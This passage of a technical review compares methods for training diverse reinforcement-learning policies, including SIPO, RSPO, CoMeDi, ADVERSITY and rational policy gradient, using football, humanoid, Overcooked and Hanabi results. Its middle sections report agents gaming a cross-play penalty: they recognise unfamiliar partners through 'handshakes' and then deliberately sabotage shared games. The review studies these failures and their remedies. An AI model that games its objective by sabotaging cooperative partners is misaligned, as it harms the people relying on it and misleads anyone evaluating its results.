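Fu and colleagues compared sequential and joint training on fields with four or five landmarks at random positions, training as many policies as there were landmarks. They measured novelty as the distance between final positions and kept the landmarks far enough apart for the threshold to permit one policy per landmark. Over six seeds, sequential training found an average of 3.5 of the four landmarks, and joint training found 2.0. With five landmarks, the averages were 4.5 and 2.2.

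They attribute the gap to exploration. Each sequential round needs little enough computation to run for longer, and it tolerates more random movement, while joint training converged only with very little exploration. If restarts were equally likely to end at any landmark, four restarts would find 2.7 of four landmarks on average, and five would find 3.4 of five. Joint training found fewer, so its problem was probably learning to reach landmarks reliably. Sequential training did better than equal-chance restarts but did not always find every landmark, whereas RSPO had found all four in its first four rounds on a similar field.

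In the humanoid experiment, each method trained four policies with five seeds. The diversity score was the average difference between policies in the turning forces at the robot's joints, which SIPO did not use in training.

| Method | Difference in joint forces | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| SIPO, Wasserstein version | 0.71 | 3763 |
| SIPO, RBF version | 0.53 | 3508 |
| RSPO | 0.53 | 1455 |
| DvD | 0.40 | 4498 |
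| DIPG | 0.12 | 5191 |
| SMERL | 0.01 | 4253 |
| PPO alone | not given | 5299 |

SIPO's policies earned about 30% less reward than ordinary PPO, and RSPO's earned 73% less. A robot that moves badly can also produce a difference in forces, so RSPO's score of 0.53 may not represent useful ways of walking. SIPO's lead is uncertain because the Wasserstein score had a standard deviation of 0.23 across seeds. In the version using camera images, the robot learned to run normally, hop on its left leg, hop on its right leg, and take small steps while balancing with its hands.

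The average return fell by 52% from the first round to the fourth in the RBF version (from 4864 to 2333), but by only 8% in the Wasserstein version (from 3909 to 3590). Much of that contrast comes from the gap in the first round, when both versions ran the same unconstrained algorithm because there were no earlier policies to differ from. By the fourth round, the Wasserstein version had the higher return.

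Fu and colleagues measured state entropy on the two StarCraft maps where Zhou, Fu and colleagues had counted RSPO's strategies by eye. On the easier map, SIPO's RBF version scored 0.038 and its Wasserstein version 0.036, compared with 0.032 for the best earlier methods. On the harder map, the RBF version scored 0.072 and the best rival 0.070, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether that rival was RSPO or DIPG. The researchers had found state entropy misleading in football, but they argue that it suits StarCraft because different winning strategies usually occupy different parts of the map. The measure somewhat favours SIPO, which trains its policies to visit different states, so these scores are weak evidence that SIPO finds more strategies in StarCraft.

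### Counting passing routes in football

The football experiments used the task with three attackers and the two eleven-player tasks, the counter-attack and the corner kick.

To count strategies, the researchers reduced each policy to the route the ball takes through the team.

1. Take a run in which the team scores, and find the player nearest to the ball at every step.
2. Remove the steps where even the nearest player is more than 0.03 away in the game's units, since the ball is then usually travelling between players.
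3. Merge consecutive repeats of the same player into one entry.
4. Count two policies as the same strategy if the resulting lists are identical.

If player 1 passes to player 2, who shoots, the list is [1, 2]. If player 2 returns the ball and player 1 shoots, the list is [1, 2, 1], which counts as a different strategy. The researchers first tried the game's own record of who has the ball, but found it too inaccurate.

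This rule ignores idle players and duplicate actions. But it can split one strategy in two if the ball rolls close to an extra player, and it can merge two attacks in which the passes are the same but the players run differently. Because the rule works from winning episodes, a policy that rarely scores can still contribute a strategy.

The table gives the average number of strategies over three seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

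| Method | Three attackers, 4 policies | Counter-attack, 4 policies | Corner, 4 policies | Three attackers, 10 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPO, RBF version | 3.0 (0.8) | 3.3 (0.5) | 2.7 (0.5) | 4.3 (0.5) |
| SIPO, Wasserstein version | 3.0 (0.0) | 3.0 (0.8) | 3.0 (0.8) | 5.7 (0.5) |
| DIPG | 2.7 (0.5) | 2.3 (0.5) | 1.7 (0.5) | 3.7 (0.5) |
| SMERL | 1.3 (0.5) | 1.3 (0.5) | 1.0 (0.0) | not given |
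| DvD | 3.0 (0.8) | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |
| RSPO | 2.0 (0.0) | 2.0 (0.0) | 1.6 (0.5) | 2.3 (0.5) |
| Restarts | 2.7 (0.5) | 1.7 (0.5) | 2.0 (0.8) | not given |

With only three seeds, one extra strategy in one run changes an average by 0.33. That is the size of SIPO's lead over restarts on the task with three attackers, where the three runs total nine strategies for SIPO and eight for restarts. The lead is much larger with eleven players. Over all nine runs that trained four policies each (36 policies per method), the counts total 27 for each version of SIPO, 20 for DIPG, 19 for restarts and 17 for RSPO.

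Fu and colleagues point out that a maximum score of four narrows the spread of results, because restarts already find two or three strategies. Six of the ten results for earlier methods on the four-policy tasks fall below the restart score, although the paper describes that score as a lower limit for the other methods. Adding a novelty objective can therefore produce fewer strategies than ordinary restarts.

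Training ten policies leaves more room for differences, and the Wasserstein version's lead of two strategies over DIPG is some of the paper's best evidence for SIPO. RSPO gained little from six more rounds, going from 2.0 strategies to 2.3. The paper lacks a comparison with ten restarts. If a restart were equally likely to end at any of four strategies, four restarts would find about 2.7 on average, which matches the published figure. Ten would find about 3.8, level with DIPG and well below the Wasserstein version's 5.7. But this estimate assumes there are no rare strategies, and ten restarts could do considerably better if they sometimes found some.

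The paper's headline figures are six strategies with three attackers and four in each eleven-player task. These come from the better runs, and the averages are lower. In the seven-round run the paper illustrates, the first policy involves all three attackers and distracts the defender. Others pass quickly and shoot, or play a "one-two", in which a player passes, runs past the defender and receives the ball back. SIPO found the one-two with every seed, while no other method found it in any run. This is stronger evidence of useful variety than a difference of one in the average number of strategies.

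Some of the variety came at the cost of winning. These are the average percentages of test games won.

| Method | Three attackers | Counter-attack | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPO, RBF version | 93 | 70 | 72 |
| SIPO, Wasserstein version | 82 | 41 | 56 |
| DIPG | 93 | 46 | 75 |
| RSPO | 94 | 76 | 23 |
| Restarts | 92 | 50 | 71 |

With four policies, the RBF version found more strategies than restarts did and won at least as often. The Wasserstein version won less often, and its later policies were unreliable. Its fourth counter-attack policy won 17% of games, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across seeds. This could mean that two seeds almost never scored and one won about half its games. A new strategy needs only one winning run to be counted, so such a policy would add as much to the count as a reliable one.

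Fu and colleagues ran all the other methods themselves and did not tune every method equally. They fitted SIPO's thresholds to each football task and tried three weights for DIPG. For RSPO, they reused the settings from the harder StarCraft map, although Zhou and colleagues had found that the best novelty setting varied almost fourfold between tasks. RSPO might therefore have scored higher on football with tuning. But Fu and Wu helped develop RSPO and used its public code, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood the method.

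They also left out three methods that did not work in their own tests. TrajDi (called TrajDiv in the RSPO comparison) failed to converge on the task with three attackers and ran out of memory on the other two tasks. DOMiNO scored only 0.01 on the humanoid. A method that maximises state entropy did not finish a training run within 48 hours.

### What the ablations imply for reward switching

Fu and colleagues changed one part of the Wasserstein version at a time, retrained four policies after each change, and judged by eye how many were distinct.

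| Version | Three attackers | Counter-attack | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Cross-entropy instead of distance between states | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Filter instead of adjustable multipliers | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Multipliers fixed at 0.2 | 1.0 | did not converge | did not converge |
| Joint training | 2.7 | out of memory | out of memory |

RSPO differs from SIPO in measuring novelty by actions and in switching rewards with a filter. The ablations test these differences separately. Measuring novelty by actions, using cross-entropy, reduced the number of strategies mainly with eleven players, where a policy can count as new by changing actions that don't affect play. The filter caused a larger drop on every task. SIPO with cross-entropy and adjustable multipliers scored slightly better than RSPO. This suggests that RSPO's football results suffered at least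 as much from reward switching as from its measure of novelty.

The filter test has a serious weakness because Fu and colleagues kept all the settings from the complete method, including a threshold chosen for an average over many runs. The filter applies that threshold to each trajectory separately, which is a different and often stricter test. The size of the intrinsic reward also matters more under switching, because a rejected trajectory earns nothing else. RSPO, with settings designed for its filter, found more strategies than this version on all three tasks. The ablation shows that switching cannot simply replace the multipliers inside SIPO, but it doesn't show how well a tuned filter would work with a state-distance measure.

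The hockey study by Fuchs and colleagues is a reason not to dismiss filters too quickly. Their filter worked without any intrinsic reward, and ten rounds still produced ten different strategies. They chose Soft Actor-Critic, which rewards randomness in the policy's actions, because the agent has to keep exploring once the old strategies stop earning reward. Their novelty test uses only the type and position of the shot. Filters seem to work when the test is simple and the agent explores widely, and both are harder to achieve in football with eleven players.

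Fu and colleagues report results for only one fixed multiplier, 0.2, so its scores are weaker evidence than they appear. DIPG also uses a bonus with a fixed weight, and it found 2.7, 2.3 and 1.7 strategies after some tuning. It is the closest comparison for the RBF version of SIPO because both used the same state features and kernel width. Over the nine runs with four policies, DIPG found 20 strategies and the RBF version found 27. Other differences between the methods may explain some of that gap, but it is consistent with an advantage for adjustable weights.

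Joint training did much better here than on the landmark fields. With three attackers, it found eight strategies over three runs, one fewer than sequential training. It failed on the larger tasks because it needed more memory than the 24 gigabytes on the researchers' graphics card, so those failures don't measure the quality of its solutions. Sequential training needs less memory, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it can take longer because its rounds can't run at the same time.

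More recent work also shows that joint training can succeed on demanding tasks. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* trained eight policies together on each of four Atari games, for ten million steps per policy, with a term that pushes the policies apart. Their average scores were close to or above those of eight independently trained policies in every game, and their behaviour was more varied. In the submarine game Seaquest, all the independent policies patrolled near the sea floor. In four of five seeds, the best of the jointly trained policies operated just below the surface and outscored every independent one. The experiment did not include a sequential method, so it doesn't show whether joint or sequential training finds more strategies for the same amount of training.

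## 2023 to 2026: excluded actions, incompatible partners and trajectory search

In *Diversity for Contingency*, Rietz and Stork (2023) restrict which actions a new policy can take, whereas RSPO and SIPO let it act freely and adjust its reward. They want an agent to have spare solutions in case something blocks its usual route.

### Forbidding the actions that earlier policies prefer

The first round is ordinary training with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the algorithm that Fuchs and colleagues used for their hockey attackers. From the second round on, the agent may take action a in state s only if every reference policy gives it a low enough probability:

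πⱼ(a | s) ≤ εⱼ for all j < k

An *indicator function* Iⱼ(s, a) equals 1 if the action meets this condition for reference j and 0 if it doesn't. The policy that actually acts in round k is

π̂ₖ(a | s) ∝ πₖ(a | s) · I₁(s, a) · … · Iₖ₋₁(s, a)

where πₖ is the network in training and ∝ means that the remaining probabilities are scaled up to total 1. Rietz and Stork call this step a projection. The program carries it out by *rejection sampling*: it draws an action from πₖ, discards it if any indicator is 0, and draws again.

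Suppose the reference goes right with probability 0.9 and up or down with probability 0.05 each, and ε is 0.5. If the new network proposes right with probability 0.6, up with 0.3 and down with 0.1, the rule removes right, and the agent goes up 75% of the time and down 25%. The agent needs 2.5 draws per step on average, but would need 100 if the network proposed right 99% of the time.

With continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the rule limits the probability density. A reference that steers straight ahead on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, has a peak density of about 2, so ε = 0.5 forbids every angle within 0.33 of straight ahead. A reference with a standard deviation of 1 has a peak density of only 0.4, so the same ε forbids nothing. RSPO's filter can also stop working when a reference acts too randomly.

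Two parts of SAC have to change. The critic, a network that estimates future return, must average over the actions that the agent is allowed to take next. Otherwise it would credit states with rewards that the agent cannot reach. The actor, which is the policy network, normally moves towards actions that the critic rates highly, but the critic never observes the result of a forbidden action and its estimates there are unreliable. For forbidden samples, Rietz and Stork therefore replace the critic's guidance with a term based on the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference. (They print the divergence as part of a quantity that training minimises, which would draw the two policies together, so the sign is probably a mistake.)

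The method uses no novelty reward, so it needs no weight to balance one against the task reward. It also evaluates each action immediately, whereas RSPO cannot determine whether a run keeps its task reward until the run ends.

### When only one action works

The rule applies in every state, so it is much stricter than RSPO's filter. In the earlier ten-step example, a run that went up at three steps passed the filter, but under this rule with ε = 0.5, the new policy would have to go up at all ten.

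If two routes to a goal begin with the same corridor, and only "right" leads through it, the reference will nearly always go right there. The rule then forbids the one action that works, so the second policy never leaves the corridor. Rietz and Stork do not discuss this case, but it follows from the rule. Raising ε above 0.9 would allow "right" in the corridor, but it would also allow it in every other state, because each reference has one threshold for all states. Several references can also together exclude every action. With three actions and three references that each prefer a different one, rejection sampling would never end.

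An agent that steers continuously might escape by weaving, going slightly too far left and then slightly too far right. But it could weave along the whole old route and satisfy the rule without finding a new route.

Rietz and Stork tested the method in a simple maze with a short middle path and longer ways around. Ordinary SAC learned the middle path with small local variations, because the longer paths earned less total reward. After training the extra policies, they blocked parts of the route. When the agent detected a change, it backed up some steps, followed one of the extra policies for a while, and then returned to the original policy, repeating this from earlier points if necessary. The agent recovers this way in the runs they illustrate, which they contrast with runs where it tried random actions. They give no success rates, chose the numbers of steps by hand, and leave comparisons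 with other methods to future work. The experiment demonstrates the idea but doesn't measure how many solutions the rule finds.

### Measuring difference by swapping partners

In a cooperative game, if a player from one team can replace a player in another without changing the score, the differences between the teams probably don't affect the outcome and can be ignored. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, build a sequential method on this test. They call a team's joint policy a *convention*. *Self-play* pairs players from the same convention, and *cross-play* pairs players from different ones.

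They derive the measure from what a collection of conventions is for. Suppose an agent will meet unknown partners and can use whichever convention in its collection suits each partner best. Adding a new convention πₙ raises the expected score by at least

p · ( J(πₙ, πₙ) − max over j of J(πₙ, πⱼ) )

where p is the probability of meeting a partner who follows πₙ. Such a partner could already have earned the second term with the best of the old conventions and now earns the first. No other partner loses anything, because the old conventions remain available.

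Each round keeps the earlier conventions fixed and maximises

J(πₙ, πₙ) − α · J(πₙ, π*)

where π* is the earlier convention that works best with the new one. Sarkar and colleagues illustrate this with a game called Blind Bandits, in which two players choose left or right several times without seeing each other's choices. Many conventions lead to one outcome, S, and all of them work together. A single convention leads to another outcome, G, and works with none of the others. A method that rewards differences in action probabilities can keep collecting versions of S. With α = 1, a second version of S scores zero, because its cross-play return cancels its self-play return, while G keeps its full score. In ten training runs, the second convention consistently reached G.

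Counting only the most compatible predecessor helps avoid duplicate policies. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) describes a game in which players meet at one of four corners, and examines objectives that add up cross-play over a whole set of policies. Under one of these, LIPO, four policies that cover all four corners score 36 − 48α. Four policies that cover only two corners, with two policies at each, score 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α. Under the rule of Sarkar and colleagues with α = 1, an exact copy would gain nothing, because the policy it copies is its most compatible predecessor.

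LIPO trains its whole population at once. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) notes that this can be unstable, and that training one agent at a time against frozen predecessors is more stable.

### Handshakes and sabotage

A policy can also lower its cross-play score by recognising an unfamiliar partner and then sabotaging the game. Sarkar and colleagues describe this in Overcooked, where two cooks prepare and deliver soup. One cook begins by putting a plate in an odd place, a signal the researchers call a *handshake*. A partner following the same convention picks up the plate, and the two cook normally. If the plate stays where it is, the first cook stops cooperating.

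Handshakes can score well in training because they reduce self-play deliveries only slightly. Suppose an ordinary convention delivers 10 dishes, whether with its own partner or with an earlier one. With α = 1, its score is 10 − 10 = 0. If the same convention adds a handshake that lowers self-play deliveries by 0.2 dishes, and its players deliver nothing with a partner who doesn't perform it, the score is 9.8 − 0 = 9.8. A convention that divides the work differently might deliver 9 dishes in self-play and 3 in cross-play, for a score of 6. Training would therefore favor the handshake convention, even though its players cook in the same way as under the ordinary convention once the handshake is over.

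*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same thing in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the players use a limited supply of hints to work out which cards to play. A policy trained to score well with itself and badly with an earlier policy learned to identify its partner. With the earlier policy, it deliberately played unplayable cards, which ends the game quickly.

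This is another trivially different solution, but state-distance measures would not necessarily prevent it, because a sabotaged game visits very different states from a normal one. The usefulness formula accounts for it because hardly any real partner would follow such a convention, so p is close to zero and the guaranteed gain disappears. Sarkar and colleagues leave p out of the training objective because nobody knows its value in advance.

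### Two ways to hide the partner

Both groups try to stop a policy from learning whom it is playing with. Cui and colleagues' method, ADVERSITY, trains a new policy against one fixed earlier policy, and at each move it proceeds as follows.

1. The new policy chooses an action from what it has observed so far.
2. The algorithm then picks a partner at random, either the earlier policy, with probability λ, or the new policy itself.
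3. It imagines a set of hidden cards that fits the observed moves. If it picked the earlier policy, it assumes that this policy made all of those moves.
4. It applies the action and the partner's reply to the imagined game. The reward counts as a penalty if the partner was the earlier policy.

The algorithm picks the partner after the action, so the policy cannot use the history to work out whether to help or to harm. When the new policy is its own partner, the imagined cards come from a model of an earlier training stage, which prevents the two players from giving arbitrary secret meanings to their moves. Cui and colleagues report that ADVERSITY produced several strong Hanabi policies with distinct and reasonable styles of play. The method requires a turn-based game with visible actions and hidden information, and a simulator that can start from imagined positions.

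Sarkar and colleagues wanted a method that also works when both players can see everything, so there are no hidden cards to imagine. Their solution, *mixed-play*, adds training games with two phases. Up to a randomly chosen step, each action comes from either self-play or cross-play at random. The rest of the game is pure self-play, and only this part counts towards training, with positive rewards. A failed handshake might therefore come just before a phase that rewards cooperation, and a policy that starts to sabotage loses those rewards.

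The complete method, CoMeDi, maximises

J(πₙ, πₙ) − α · J(πₙ, π*) + β · J_mixed(πₙ, π*)

where J_mixed is the return from the second phases. Like the early novelty bonuses, it has weights that the experimenter must choose.

### Results on a balance beam and with people

The clearest test of β is a game on a line with five positions. Two players move at the same time and earn a reward when they land on the same position. They must move at every step, and stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first convention scored a perfect 2.0 in self-play and 1.368 with a hand-written partner that prefers to go right, but only 0.384 with one that prefers to go left. A useful second convention would work with the left-biased partner.

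| Mixed-play weight β | Self-play score | Cross-play score with first convention | Cross-play games in which a player leaves the line | Score with left-biased partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

The version without mixed-play has the lowest cross-play score, so choosing by that score would select the policy that jumps off the line. With β = 1, the second convention follows exactly the same path as the first in 24% of cross-play games. The best setting is β = 0.5, between these two.

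The second convention was still useful despite the sabotage. If half the partners are left-biased and half right-biased, and each is paired with whichever convention plays better with it, the first convention alone averages 0.876. Adding the sabotaging convention raises the average to 1.248, while adding the one trained with β = 0.5 instead raises it to 1.376. So about three-quarters of the gain came from the cross-play penalty alone, at least with these two partners.

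Sarkar and colleagues then tested their method with 25 people in an Overcooked kitchen where two cooks can easily get in each other's way. They generated eight conventions and trained one agent on all of them, which averaged 3.68 points with human partners. An agent trained on conventions found without mixed-play scored 2.48, one based on differences in action probabilities scored 2.24, and one from ordinary self-play scored 2.08. Participants paired with an expert human averaged 3.25, slightly less than with the agent, though the evidence for that difference is weaker (p = 0.045) than for the agent's lead over the other three (p < 0.001).

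The researchers also checked which conventions people used. Of 5,000 of the agent's observations, 2,349 clearly matched one of the eight. Half of these matched the first convention, the product of ordinary self-play, and a quarter matched the third. Three conventions were never the best match. Twenty of the 25 people mostly followed the first convention, three the eighth and two the third. The additional rounds thus found some behaviour that people use, but less than the count of eight conventions suggests.

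### An independent test of the remedy

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, ran CoMeDi and found that it still produced sabotage. In a small Overcooked kitchen called Cramped Room, its policies scored 220 in self-play and 2 in cross-play. Recordings showed that in cross-play the agents stopped their partner from finishing a dish by standing in front of the plates, so the gap between the scores is not good evidence of two incompatible strategies. Policies trained with a plain cross-play penalty blocked their partner in the same way, scoring 240 in self-play and 1.25 in cross-play.

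They also used a game in which two players collect red or green coins and earn a reward if their coins match. To make sabotage easy to see, they added one square where both players lose 0.1 for every step that either spends on it. CoMeDi learned to accumulate a large negative score there in cross-play.

They explain the failure with a game that lasts a single move, so neither player can recognise the other from earlier behaviour. Player X chooses A or B, player Y chooses C, D or E, and both receive the same payoff.

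| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

If the first convention is (B, E), the natural second one is (A, C), which earns 1. Swapping players between these two conventions gives 0 either way. But (A, D) scores better under a cross-play penalty. It earns 0.9, and the swapped pairs earn 0 and −1, an average of −0.5. With α = 1, its score is 1.4, compared with 1 for (A, C). Yet choosing D instead of C harms the team whatever the partner does.

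In a game of one move, mixed-play reduces to extra weight on self-play. With these payoffs, (A, C) wins only if β is greater than 4, which is eight times the best value on the balance beam, where β = 1 was already too high. The games have different scales, so the two values are not directly comparable, but the example shows that hiding the partner's identity is not enough by itself.

Lauffer and colleagues add a requirement of rationality, meaning that each policy must be the best reply to at least one possible partner. This rules out D and leaves C and E. To enforce the requirement, they give each policy a training partner called a manipulator. They train the policy only to maximise its score with its manipulator, and they train the manipulator to make the policies score badly with each other. Training the manipulator requires calculating how a change in it would alter the policy's next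 learning step, as LOLA does for opponents in the prisoner's dilemma.

Rational policy gradient found one policy for each colour in the coin game. When paired, the two policies first collected different coins, then adapted and still earned some reward. In Cramped Room, both policies scored 240, whether paired with themselves or with each other. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen allows very little real variety.

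That conclusion seems a bit too strong, because another of their experiments found an incompatible but rational partner in the same kitchen. A policy trained by ordinary self-play relied on both cooks circling clockwise. When its partner circled the other way, their joint score fell from 240 to 4.6, though both directions are reasonable conventions. The two policies trained together probably learned to work with either direction, which is useful for teamwork but hides a difference that a search for distinct strategies should report.

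Rational policy gradient also trains all the policies and manipulators together rather than in sequence. With populations of two, it takes roughly six times as long as self-play. It needs large batches because its gradient estimates are noisy, and there is no proof that the policies it reaches are rational. For sequential training, the cross-play penalty is still a useful measure, but someone has to watch the cross-play games before counting a low score as a new strategy.

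### Searching for trajectories before training policies

A better measure of difference does not help if training never produces different behaviour. In Monster-Hunt, RSPO's filter correctly rejected apple-eating runs, but the policy rarely did anything else. Braun and colleagues argue that robot arms have the same problem, because a newly initialised network covers only a small part of the possible movements and a diversity objective then improves on small differences within that part.

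Adding independent random noise to each action is a weak remedy because the changes mostly cancel out. A hundred random nudges of size 1 along a line typically move an arm about 10 units from its starting point, whereas a hundred in the same direction move it 100. Going round the far side of an obstacle requires sustained movement in one direction, which independent noise rarely produces.

Braun and colleagues therefore search for whole movements first. They describe a trajectory by a *spline*, a smooth curve defined by a few control points, and moving one point bends the whole path. With six control points in two dimensions, a complete movement needs 12 numbers, while a policy network has thousands of parameters.

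An evolution strategy, which tries random variations and shifts towards the better ones, improves several groups of splines at once. Each group i receives the reward

(1 − wᵢ) · novelty + wᵢ · task reward, with wᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−λᵢ))

Novelty at each step is log(1 + d), where d is the distance to the nearest state that another group reaches at the same step. The multiplier λᵢ rises when the group's task return is below a fixed fraction of the best known return and falls when the group does well. At λᵢ = 0, novelty and task reward have equal weight, and at λᵢ = 2, task reward gets 88% of the weight. In one test, this adjustable weight produced more varied trajectories than a fixed weight, with no loss of task reward.

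The resulting movements are *open-loop*, meaning that the robot repeats them without reacting to what happens. A second stage turns them into policies that react. It trains one network on equal amounts of new experience and good trajectories from the search, with an extra input that selects the behaviour. Training still rewards differences between the behaviours, as in DOMiNO, the occupancy-based method that Braun and colleagues build on.

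They compared the two-stage method with DOMiNO alone and with DOMiNO plus random action noise. In the first task, a robot moved a rod through a maze of cylinders, and each method trained ten behaviours. DOMiNO alone solved the task but found only a few of the routes. Adding noise helped somewhat, while the two-stage method found almost every route without collisions.

In the second task, each method learned four behaviours for pushing a cube as far as possible from the centre of a table. Only the two-stage method pushed the cube in four different directions. The others mostly varied smaller details, such as the way the cube was facing as it left the table. Their diversity scores were also lower, so in this case the better set of solutions did score higher, but the other methods had not found it. This is good evidence that poor exploration limited them here, although the experiments used only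 five seeds and the returns varied a lot.

When Braun and colleagues trained policies on the same varied trajectories with the task reward alone, the policies became less varied, though their returns were slightly higher. Varied trajectories were therefore not enough to keep the policies fully distinct without a diversity objective. The researchers had not yet compared their search with exploration methods more sophisticated than random noise, so other techniques might close some of the gap.

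Their policies train in parallel, so the result applies only indirectly to sequential training. It does fit what Fu and colleagues saw on the landmark fields, where sequential training beat joint training because it allowed more random movement in each round. A sequential method could also start each round from a different trajectory found in advance, instead of from a random network. But neither Braun and colleagues nor Rietz and Stork ran RSPO or SIPO, so their experiments provide no independent check on how many strategies either method finds.

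### Varied answers from one language model

Training language models with automatically checked answers tends to narrow the range of solutions they give. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a model to write several answers in a single response and scores them on several rewards with randomly drawn weights. If one answer scores best when the first reward has most of the weight and another scores best when the second does, a response containing both can score well under either weighting. The aim is to give a later search more useful candidates to choose from.

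*Vector Policy Optimization* trains one model to produce all the answers and encourages variety within each response. Iterative learning would instead train one model, freeze it, and then train a second to solve the same problems in ways the first would be unlikely to use. RSPO's negative log-likelihood would be easy to compute here, because a language model already assigns a probability to every word it writes. But the second model could then count as different by rewording the first model's solution, much as a football policy can by changing the actions of an idle player.
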